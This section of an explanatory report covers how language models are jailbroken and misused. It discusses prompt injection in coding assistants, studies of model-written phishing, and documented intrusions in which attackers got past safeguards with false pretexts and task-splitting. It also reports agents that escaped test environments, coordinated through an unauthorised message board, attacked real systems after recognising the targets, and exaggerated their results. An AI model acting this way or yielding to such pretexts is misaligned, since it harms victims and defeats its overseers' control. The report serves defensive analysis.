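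Models vary in their resistance, as they did in TicketOracle. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant of the models tested with Copilot, but could still reliably trick it. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Stepankin also expected that better models might eventually need fewer user confirmations, which would make any remaining failures more damaging.

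The application fixes work even if the model does whatever the attacker wants, but each closes only one path. An assistant under an attacker's influence can still write harmful code into a project, and a programmer may later run that code without noticing. Checking file destinations will not prevent this, because the assistant is supposed to write code there. A model that resists the attacker's instructions would help here.

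### Is a jailbreak itself a vulnerability?

The CVE entries for Copilot and Cursor place the fault in the application. Each lists the affected versions of a software product and the version with the fix, and neither lists a language model as the affected product. The Cursor entry mentions prompt injection in its title, but classes the flaw as command injection and as the use of functions from an untrusted source. Cursor treated the prompt injection as a separate vulnerability. Its advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, says an attacker could exploit the flaw "if chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability".

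The severity scores show that the scoring system fits models poorly. Both attacks begin with planted text and work only if the model follows it. Microsoft rated the Copilot attack as low in complexity and requiring user action, while GitHub, which issued the Cursor entry, rated that attack as high in complexity and requiring no user action. The scoring system has no separate metric for the probability that a model will comply, so scorers have to leave it out or include it under another metric.

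Microsoft argues that a model is not a security boundary, and that developers should treat every tool setting a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. On that view, a jailbreak alone breaches nothing, because nobody should have relied on the model to keep attackers out. There are also practical arguments for this position. A jailbreak usually has no faulty line of code that a developer can correct, and it may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Its consequences also depend on the application, since the same successful input might produce a rude reply in one product and delete a database in another. If researchers filed a CVE entry for every wording that worked, the catalogue would fill with entries that no update could fully resolve.

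One argument for calling a jailbreak a vulnerability is that it defeats refusals and filters that providers present as protection and businesses depend on. Providers can also block particular jailbreaks, so researchers have a reason to report them and providers have a reason to track them. An outsider may misuse a chat model without exploiting a flawed application. If the model's safeguards are the only barrier to harmful help, it would be odd to say that defeating them exposes no weakness.

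Much of the disagreement depends on which product is being discussed. A jailbreak is a failure of a safeguard the model provider built, whether or not anyone assigns it a vulnerability number. When a business connects a model to its own systems, the vulnerability there is usually that nothing checks for harmful output before the systems act on it.

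## Phishing written or sent by a manipulated model

Phishing relies on the recipient to act, so an attacker needs no flaw in a database or command shell. Attackers can use either route described earlier. An outsider can have a model of their choice write the message and then send it from an address they control, or an attacker can make the target company's own assistant write and send it.

### Messages from the company's own assistant

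Suppose an attacker's planted text makes the coffee-machine company's assistant tell a customer to confirm her delivery address through a link. The email comes from the company's real support address, so it passes checks for forged senders. It has the company's usual greeting and tone because the system prompt and past replies shape it. It can mention her order number and her cracked water tank. She is expecting a reply because she wrote to the company first.

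An outsider has to pretend to belong to the organisation, and many try. *PiMRef* (2025), a study of phishing detection, found that 30% of the phishing emails in a decoy inbox claimed to come from HR staff or from the organisation's own mail system. It also found that phishers rarely put effort into answering people who write back, whereas a support assistant routinely answers follow-up questions.

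*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on the value of a real account by simulating thefts of employees' accounts. For the study, a large US university sent one test email to each of its 9,129 employees. GPT-4 wrote about half of the emails, and a communications professional wrote the rest from the same instructions. All the emails appeared to come from internal addresses and bypassed the spam filter.

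When the email appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor, about 21% of recipients clicked the link and 11% entered data on the page it opened. When it appeared to be a job offer from an unfamiliar colleague, fewer than 5% clicked and about 1% entered data. An internal address was evidently not enough by itself. Every email came from an internal address, so the study can't measure how much the address added. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire, and they rated the address's influence on their trust at 4.77 out of 5. The questionnaire didn't go to anyone who had resisted the email.

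A customer may not trust a support assistant as much as an employee trusts a supervisor. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) cites a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which prompt injections eventually got past every defence of the email assistants under attack. Separate experiments therefore support each half of the attack, taking over the assistant and getting a recipient to click, but neither followed a planted instruction through to a click. None of the four disclosed cases described earlier involved an assistant that sent phishing emails.

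### Can a model write as well as an expert?

The evidence on outside attackers is more direct. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), recruited 101 people in and around universities. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and expected "targeted marketing emails". The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

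- The control group got a lightly edited spam email about a research workshop, and 12% clicked.
- The second group got an email by human experts that offered a place on a research project, and 54% clicked.
- For the third group, a program built on GPT-4o searched the web for each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an individual email from the results. Again 54% clicked.
- The fourth group got emails from the same program after the researchers had checked and sometimes corrected them, and 56% clicked.

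The program built an accurate and sufficient profile in 88% of cases. Most of the human corrections changed only a word or two.

The personalised emails clearly did better than the spam. The study provides much weaker evidence that the model matches an expert. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the fully automated emails' click rate runs from roughly 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the program researched each person. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting error extended the link over another 25 words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

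Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a larger test on the 7,741 employees of a German university. They found public information about 4,010 employees by searching for their email addresses. Small open-weight models on the researchers' own hardware then wrote a profile of each person, chose a fictitious sender and composed an email. For 100 randomly chosen people, a senior researcher did the same by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Other employees got a generic email written by a person or a model. The university had told everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all click rates.

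| Test | Human-written emails clicked | Model-written emails clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, research-related emails | 54% | 54% (56% with human help) |
| Bethany and colleagues, request from a supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Bethany and colleagues, upcoming event | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Bethany and colleagues, job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Czybik and colleagues, generic email | 4.1% | 3.7% |
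| Czybik and colleagues, personalised email | 24.2% | 10.4% |

The last two rows include only delivered emails. Czybik and colleagues divide by the number sent instead, which gives 10.0% for the model's personalised emails.

The models did about as well as people on generic emails, and GPT-4 did better on the event email. The human in the German test got more than twice as many clicks as the models with individually researched emails. Those models were small, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in an informal trial, so stronger models might narrow the gap.

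The German study's main claim is that personalisation by a model nearly triples the click rate. Part of that difference arises because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who clicked less. A few hundred employees with public information also got generic emails, and between 5.6% and 7.6% of them clicked the model-written one. Personalisation raised the click rate by about half compared with that group.

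A 2025 study by Weinz and colleagues compared traditional, QR-code and model-written phishing in three organisations. It covered 36,699 people, according to Czybik and colleagues. Click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, where a few clicks can be enough to produce such a rate. The model-written emails sometimes did better than the traditional ones.

### When personal details backfire

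More information about a target does not always make a better email. In the German test, employees with short or medium-length profiles clicked on about 12% of the model's emails, while those with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3%. When given long profiles, the models paraphrased more and used fewer concrete details. Employees with long profiles may also have been more careful, although they were only slightly less likely than the others to click on generic emails.

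*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examined which details make phishing emails more persuasive. The researchers asked 180 working adults in the US for facts about their jobs and had GPT-4o write phishing emails at four levels of detail. The first level used only the workplace. The others added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker and a shared project. With each step up, the odds that a participant said they would open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the first level to the last. But a wrong or vague detail made people suspicious, as did a request that would normally arrive some other way. The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing, so their answers are not a forecast of real clicks.

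In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used five models to write 17,916 phishing emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 users. Another 70 people rated a sample for suspicion on a scale from 1 to 5. The model-written phishing averaged 2.75, while real phishing emails averaged 4.44. The raters who saw the model-written phishing gave genuine business emails an average of 3.11, so on average they found the phishing less suspicious than the genuine emails.

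This result concerns the perceptions of raters who saw screenshots of emails about somebody else's life, without working links. A typical email contained only one or two facts from the target's posts and many more names and places that the model had made up. The target could spot those inventions, though a stranger can't, and participants in Francia and colleagues' study distrusted that kind of mistake.

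### From an email to a stolen account

Heiding and Lermen tested emails from several commercial models on 108 older volunteers in California. They sent 268 emails, one to three per person, and 12 people clicked a link. The researchers report that the emails "compromised" 11% of participants.

That figure is a share of people (12 ÷ 108). The share of emails that worked was about 4.5% (12 ÷ 268). The two differ because most people had more than one chance to click. With an average of about 2.5 emails each and a 4.5% chance per email, the formula for repeated attempts gives:

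1 − (1 − 0.045)^2.5 ≈ 11%

The lower figure is the better comparison with studies that sent each person a single email. The higher figure is closer to what an attacker cares about, since attackers can also email someone more than once.

The samples are too small to rank the models. Emails written by Meta's model got eight clicks out of 91, and GPT's got none out of 33. At 95% confidence, no clicks in 33 emails is compatible with a true click rate of up to about 9%, which is about the rate for Meta's model. The emails also used different stories.

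"Compromised" is a strong word for someone who only clicked a link, which in this study led straight to a page explaining the experiment. In a real attack, the victim would usually still have to enter a password or card number, and a stolen password may not be enough if the account also requires a code or security key. At the US university, 44% of the people who clicked then entered data. The share was about half for the supervisor's email and under a quarter for the job offer, so whether people enter data after clicking also depends on the email's story. None of these experiments included an attempt to log in to anyone's account.

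### The "up to 50 times" claim

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what automation is worth to a criminal. Their model subtracts what the phisher could have earned in an ordinary job:

profit per email = (payoff × chance of a click × chance that a click pays) − running costs − (hourly wage × hours spent)

An industry estimate puts the payoff from one successful phishing attack at $136. An expert spends 30 minutes on each email, with running costs of one cent, while an automated email takes one minute of human time and costs five cents to run. The researchers lacked good data on how often a click leads to money, so they used three rates from online marketing: 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%.

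Take the middle rate and the world average wage, which they put at $2.25 an hour. An automated email brings in $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 = $1.72 on average, or $1.63 after costs. An expert's email leaves $0.60. The phisher can send 60 automated emails an hour but only two by hand, which produces the large differences in this table of hourly profits:

| Clicks that pay | Expert, US wage | Automated, US wage | Expert, world average wage | Automated, world average wage |
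|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | −$1.40 | $21.10 |
| 2.35% | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $1.20 | $98.00 |
| 7.9% | −$22.90 | $309.60 | $9.40 | $341.90 |

The paper states that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but that number does not follow from these figures. Automation earns about 82 times as much as the expert at the middle rate and the lower wage, and about 36 times as much at the highest rate. In every other case the expert loses money, so a ratio is not meaningful.

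Hourly profits are also calculated as if the phisher never runs out of targets. If both methods reach the same targets, an automated email earns 2.7 times as much as an expert's at the middle rate and 1.2 times as much at the highest. Building the tool first costs an estimated $16,120. According to the paper, automation becomes more profitable than manual work at about 5,000 targets. At the lower wage, automation saves only about a dollar per email, so the break-even point calculated from the paper's own inputs is about 16,000 targets.

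The click rates come from volunteers who had agreed to receive emails. In the German test, automated emails had a click rate of 10.4%, compared with 24.2% for emails that took the researcher seven minutes each. With those values, the middle rate and the lower wage, the same formula gives about $15 an hour for automation and $4 for manual work. Automation still earns more, but by a factor of three or four. The German team's costs also support the general point, since their models produced emails for less than three cents each.

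### Can a model detect the emails?

Heiding and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 other emails. The ten it missed all came from a set of 53 conventional phishing emails. It caught all 301 that models had written, but the researchers had generated these with their own tool and instructions, so they probably resembled one another more than emails from 301 different criminals would.

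Only 18 of the emails were legitimate. The detector flagged none of them, but with so small a sample its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. This matters because most email is harmless. If a company receives 10,000 emails and 100 of them are phishing, a detector with the same detection rate would catch about 97 of those. It would also flag 99 legitimate emails if its false-alarm rate were 1%, and almost 1,500 if the rate were 15%.

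Detection also depends heavily on the model and its instructions. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the automated emails sent to the volunteers, while Claude flagged all of them. Some models did better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious instead of what it was for. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that models working as email agents could fail more than 97% of the time when researchers chose the system prompt to make them fail.

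Conventional filters can do badly too. When the researchers tested the German university's commercial system on 3,949 emails, it flagged one. Heiding and Lermen add that attackers can run the same detection models on their drafts and keep rewriting until one passes. A language-model detector is also open to prompt injection, because the attacker wrote the text it is judging.

### Does phishing need a jailbreak?

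Most of the models Heiding and colleagues tested refused an explicit request for a phishing email, but calling it just an email got past most of these refusals. The researchers conclude that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. If so, a model given only the request and the text often has no basis for refusing.

In the US university's experiment, for example, GPT-4 received instructions to write a somewhat urgent email in which a supervisor tells an employee to enter some information through a link. The instructions did not mention phishing, and a real manager could have asked for the same thing. The email drew as many clicks as the professional's version. No safeguard is meant to block such a request, so this was not a jailbreak. The email became phishing when someone gave it a false sender and a deceptive link.

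Refusal training can teach a model to recognise some phishing requests, such as those that state a criminal purpose or ask for text posing as a named bank or a government benefits office. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had to disguise their requests because commercial models usually blocked openly malicious ones.

Heiding and Lermen measured refusals by six models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They sent each model ten requests of each of four types, 240 in total. The requests either asked openly for phishing, claimed an official research purpose, asked for a manipulative message without saying why, or asserted that the safety filters were off. GPT-5 and Claude were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the requests of at least one type.

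Each type had ten requests, so 70% means seven answers. Another language model classified the answers, with instructions to count any phishing message as "jailbroken", even one with a disclaimer. Some of those answers were not jailbreaks in the sense used here. One request was for a message in which a grandchild in distress asks a grandparent for money, which a real grandchild might want help writing. In a separate example, Meta AI wrote an email after the researchers told it outright that they wanted to scam older people. They did not have to persuade the model, so its safeguards either did not cover the request or did not work.

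Newer models have replaced all six. The 2026 tests by Timm and colleagues, described earlier, found a similar split between developers, but they covered cyberattacks and weapons, so they don't show how often current models refuse phishing requests.

Attackers would have alternatives even if the leading providers' models refused every phishing request. The German team ran its models on its own hardware, where no provider could monitor them, and still got clicks on about a tenth of its personalised emails without elaborate prompting. Attackers can also write the emails by hand, which in that test worked better but took longer. Jailbreaking a commercial model may therefore give a phisher better text or save some time, but phishing attacks rarely depend on it.

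The same is true of many messages from a company's own assistant. An instruction to send customers a delivery link looks like normal support work, so the assistant may follow it without a jailbreak. The earlier example, an email asking for card details, would probably need one.

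## Jailbroken models in real intrusions

Real intrusions using manipulated models are less well documented than the experiments and disclosed flaws described so far, because a company that suffers a break-in cannot see the attacker's conversation with the model. Most of the public evidence comes from model providers, who can read the conversations on accounts they ban, and from researchers who find files that attackers left unprotected.

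An attacker who got help from a model may not have jailbroken it. The model's safeguards may not have triggered, or it may have had none against such requests.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding assistant, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to GTG-1002, the company's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

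The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several instances of Claude, which mostly used freely available security-testing tools. A human operator chose the target and approved the main steps, such as breaking in, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

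Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such requests. The operators jailbroke the model by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate by itself. The scale and duration of the activity eventually led to its detection. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days, but by then the group had broken into some of its targets.

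Anthropic estimates from the pace and pattern of the requests, which at times reached several per second, that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. This doesn't mean that most of the intrusions would have failed without Claude, since a state-sponsored group could have given the same tasks to people. Claude's results needed checking, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery.

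Anthropic's disclosure contained no technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other companies could have searched for in their own records. Check Point Research (2026) reports that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account for this reason. Anthropic did publish indicators for several of the cases in its September 2026 report.

### False pretexts used on Gemini

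Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker with links to China who asked Gemini, Google's model, to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, in which people practise security skills on systems set up for the purpose, and Gemini provided useful information. Google adds that the attacker kept using this pretext for several weeks.

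This jailbreak is well documented because Google saw both the model's refusal and the answer it gave after the false pretext. It isn't a controlled test, since a model may answer on a second try even without a pretext, but the attacker evidently thought the pretext worked. Google notes that the same questions would have been harmless from a real competitor.

An Iranian state-sponsored group also met refusals and pretended to be a student with a final project or someone writing a security paper. The group then asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

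Google says it strengthened both the model and its classifiers after these cases. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found attackers still using invented scenarios in May 2026, such as telling Gemini to act as a security expert auditing a device.

Some attackers didn't need a pretext because their requests looked ordinary. In 2025 the Russian group APT28 used malware in Ukraine that prompted an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to write commands for collecting information about a computer and copying documents. An IT department might request the same commands when it moves staff to new machines, so there was little for a safeguard to detect. The model also added little, because malware developers can write such commands into the program themselves.

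### Anthropic's September 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they do not represent typical misuse. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

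| Attacker | Targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | More than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of another company |
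| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Students' personal data, access to a retailer's live systems and citizens' records from a government agency |
| Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking platforms | About 30 AI companies in four days | An AI vendor's access keys, but no access to the unreleased Claude model the attacker wanted |
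| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, including political parties, media and think tanks | Internal access to at least 14, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

In several cases, models did work that would once have required a team. The Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it. The Chinese-speaking group ran agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One of these efforts produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. In one attack, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

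The report does not explain how these attackers got Claude to help. They may have used false pretexts, or many of their requests may have looked like ordinary programming and security work. The cases are therefore evidence of misuse but not necessarily of jailbreaks.

Some of the attackers clearly also evaded the provider's account monitoring by using stolen API keys, which are credentials that let a program use a paid service. To the provider, such activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. The hacktivist worked with stolen keys for a month, and an extortionist used a victim's key for about three weeks.

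The attack on the AI vendor combined the two routes described at the start. The criminal used Claude to attack the vendor and also injected instructions into the vendor's automated system for evaluating AI. That system then disclosed its access keys, including those for several providers' models, and the criminal used the keys in further attacks.

Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, and that the difference was the cost. Most relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment. Installing updates would not have prevented every attack, because the hacktivist got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The hacktivist developed that attack with Claude's help.

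### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group of Anthropic's users. It analyses 832 of the accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the research organisation MITRE.

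They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. An account could therefore get a substantial score even if it had no known victim. The score measures how much concern the misuse deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Over the whole year, 574 accounts (69%) used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. Another use, lateral movement, which in a conventional intrusion means going from one machine to others inside the same network, appeared in 54 accounts (6.5%). Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

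These percentages cannot show how common AI-assisted attacks are. The study leaves out attackers who used a model other than Claude, including open-weight models they ran themselves, and those who avoided detection or left too little detail for the researchers to classify. It also counts accounts instead of attacks. One person can have several accounts, and some of the people who wrote malware may never have used it.

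Among attackers who got into a network, the share using a model for lateral movement could be much higher than 6.5%. Lateral movement is possible only after a break-in, so an account that Anthropic banned before that point would have had no reason to ask for help with it.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56%. Better detection alone could produce a rise that large. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 1,000 malicious accounts in each half of the year, 330 of medium or higher risk and 670 of low risk. In the first half, the provider catches 20% of both groups, or 66 and 134 accounts, so 33% of the sample is medium risk or higher. In the second half, it catches 52% of the riskier accounts and still 20% of the others, or 172 and 134 accounts, so the share rises to 56% although the attackers have not changed.

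The researchers also saw more requests that made sense only if the attacker was already inside a network, which suggests that some of the increase was real. But even a real increase among banned Claude users would not show what share of all intrusions involve AI. To estimate that share, researchers would need to find out how many intrusions in a representative sample involved a model.

### Operation Snowball

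In November 2026 the security company Malbear Labs described an agent that spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations hosted on its systems. Malbear named the campaign Operation Snowball. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reports that the researchers found the attacker's working folder unprotected on the internet, containing more than 70 transcripts as well as reports written by the agent.

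The agent ran on a DeepSeek model. The operator gave it a range of addresses to attack, put three machines off limits and otherwise sent short messages in Chinese, such as "Go on". The agent entered the telecom through a flaw that Cisco fixed in one of its products in August. It then exploited two much older flaws, catalogued in 2013 and 2020. When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement without being told to.

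An agent's report of what it stole is weaker evidence than a transcript of the theft, particularly since Claude exaggerated its results in the 2025 campaign.

| Shown in the transcripts, according to Malbear | Reported by the agent | Not established in Malbear's post |
|---|---|---|
| The agent extracted dozens of sets of credentials and private keys | It reached subscribers' billing records | Whether Malbear checked the agent's claims with any victim |
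| It extracted a healthcare organisation's directory data, which covers things such as user accounts | It reached millions of patient records | Which data left the victims' systems |
| It changed its approach when security software blocked it | It found about 80 backups of monitoring data on the provider's customers | Whether the attacker got into all 13 hosted organisations |

The operator had given the model a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters, and the transcripts contained no recorded refusals. The jailbreak may have worked every time, or the model might have carried out many of the tasks without it. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the same tasks without the prompt. The operator clearly intended to bypass the model's safeguards, but it is uncertain how strong they were. The high success rates of jailbreaks against DeepSeek models in the tests described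 earlier are consistent with either explanation.

### An amateur and 14 companies

The attacker in another case needed no elaborate prompt. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) describes how the attacker took over a server and used it to attack other organisations. The server's owner saved the attacker's files, including more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The files contained records of breaches at 14 or more companies.

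According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker often gave only vague instructions. Claude researched the services a company had exposed to the internet, found possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and collected credentials. It also ranked the victims by how much ransom they might pay, in a report titled "Goldmine". Help Net Security adds that the logs contained no evidence that the attacker made any money.

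The attacker presented all the requests as part of an authorised security test. Safeguards intervened nine times with Claude Opus 4.5 and once with a Codex model based on GPT-5.2, each recorded as a policy violation. All ten times, the attacker got past the safeguard by toning down the wording and stressing the supposed authorisation. In most of the other sessions, the safeguards did not respond, either because the false pretext worked from the start or because the task looked harmless.

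Ten interventions in over 1,000 sessions is less than 1%, but that isn't a refusal rate for harmful requests, because a session can contain many requests, some of them harmless, and a model can decline in an ordinary reply without recording a violation. Both models were at least a generation old when OALABS published its report. OALABS researcher Sergei argued against adding stricter refusals and doubted whether even people could always tell an authorised test from a real attack.

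Cisco Talos, a security research group, has found similar logs from other attackers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these attackers varied widely in skill, mostly used closed commercial models and easily got past the safeguards. Cisco Talos divides their activity into writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and searching for flaws to report or sell to bug bounty programmes. Unlike Anthropic's sample, these logs may include people whom a provider has not caught, but they cover only those careless enough to expose their own files.

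### Break-ins during laboratory tests

In 2026 several AI models also entered companies' systems during tests run by the models' developers, although no attacker had jailbroken them.

In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to have. Talos notes that OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for a test. The agents therefore did not need a jailbreak to attack. The failure was that they got out of the test environment.

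Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic initially missed the fourth incident and later searched about 481 million transcripts for more. According to Forkast, Claude Opus 4.7 took one of these tests four times. Each time, it identified the target as a real company in its written reasoning, and in two runs it concluded that the company must be part of the exercise. It continued in all four runs and reached a live database. Two of three affected organisations did not notice the attacks until Anthropic told them.

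The attacker who misled Gemini had invented a competition, whereas the exercise in Anthropic's tests was real but did not include the target. A model trained to doubt false claims about who is asking might have resisted the attacker. That training would not necessarily have helped in Anthropic's tests, because the request did come from the developer and the models would have had to stop because of what they learned about the target.

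The incidents also make Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign more believable, at least regarding the model's abilities. If newer models can break into real companies with no operator directing them, an earlier one could plausibly have carried out most of an intrusion under supervision.

### How much did the models add?

A model's contribution is the difference between what an attacker achieved with it and what the same attacker would have achieved without it. None of these sources could show what would have happened without the model, so the last column below is a judgement based on the attackers' apparent skill, their resources and their methods.

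| Case | What the model provided | What the attacker could probably have done without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | Labour for many simultaneous attacks | The same kinds of attack, with more staff or fewer targets |
| False competitor using Gemini | Advice on the next steps in an intrusion | Continued more slowly, since the attacker was already inside a system |
| Russian espionage group | Rapid rebuilding of malware and sorting of stolen data | Similar operations at a slower pace |
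| Lone hacktivist | Software development and work on many targets at once | Some of the attacks, but probably not all of them alone in the same time |
| Operation Snowball | Nearly all the hands-on work | Unclear, because the short messages reveal little about the operator's skill |
| Amateur with 14 victims | Technical knowledge as well as labour | Probably much less, unless another model was available |

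The speed of an attack can make the model's role seem larger than it was. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a criminal whose agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker had broken into the first organisation's cloud systems before setting up the agents. The six hours measure how quickly the agents exploited that access, not whether the attacker needed AI to get it.

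Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. This is consistent with the idea that models mainly save labour, but new orders, larger budgets or better detection by the researchers who count the attacks could also explain some or all of the increase. The number of successful attacks may not have doubled.

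A model can help an attacker a lot even if jailbreaking it adds little, because attackers have alternatives, as they do for phishing. OALABS thinks that models such as Kimi could probably do the amateur's work, and Check Point found criminals advising others to run open-weight models themselves to avoid monitoring. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes another attacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. Jailbreaking a commercial model helps these attackers only as far as that model is better than the best alternative, after accounting for any extra risk of being caught.

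Some attackers evidently think the difference is worth considerable effort. They stole keys for commercial models and bought others from brokers, and one criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased version of Claude.

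## What model providers do to stop misuse

A commercial provider usually protects a model with several safeguards at once, because each works with different information. A filter that checks a single conversation can block a harmful answer immediately, but it doesn't have access to the user's earlier requests. An investigator can review a month of those requests, though by then the attacker may already have what they wanted.

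| Safeguard | What it examines | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The text in the context window | Earlier conversations, and whether the user's claims are true |
| Input classifier | The user's request | The model's answer |
| Output classifier | The answer, as the model produces it | The request, which can change what the answer means |
| Probe | The model's internal calculations during a conversation | Earlier conversations |
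| Account monitoring | Activity on an account, often over weeks | Activity on other companies' models, and on accounts nobody has linked |
| Verified access | The applicant's identity, employer and line of work | What the applicant later does with the access |

Refusal training is part of the model, and it fails for the reasons described earlier. The other safeguards run on the provider's systems, so they do not apply when someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

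*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system that used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used it to generate artificial training examples. When a new threat appears, the developers can revise the list and generate more examples.

A probe works differently. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total, z, into a probability:

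P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A probe that reads the model's activations adds almost no work, because the model has to compute them anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They also average the probe's score over 16 tokens during training, so that one suspicious word in a harmless text doesn't trigger it.

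Account monitoring involves people as well as software. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who review suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts. They use their findings to improve the classifiers and share some findings with governments and other companies.

### A task in harmless-looking parts

Suppose someone plans to break into the coffee-machine company. On Monday he asks a model for a program that lists which of a company's servers can be reached from the internet. On Tuesday he asks for help with an error message from a mail server, and on Wednesday for a script that compresses a large folder and uploads it elsewhere. An IT department could ask for any of these, so a provider that checks each message separately has little reason to block them.

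Several weak signals can still add up. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each request of this kind is four times as likely to come from an attacker's account as from an ordinary one. If the requests are independent, the odds after n of them are:

odds of an attacker = (1 / 9,999) × 4^n

After one request, the probability that the account belongs to an attacker is 0.04%. After eight, it is about 87%. In practice, requests from one person aren't independent, so a real system would need more evidence, but the calculation shows why a provider might investigate an account without having blocked any of its messages.

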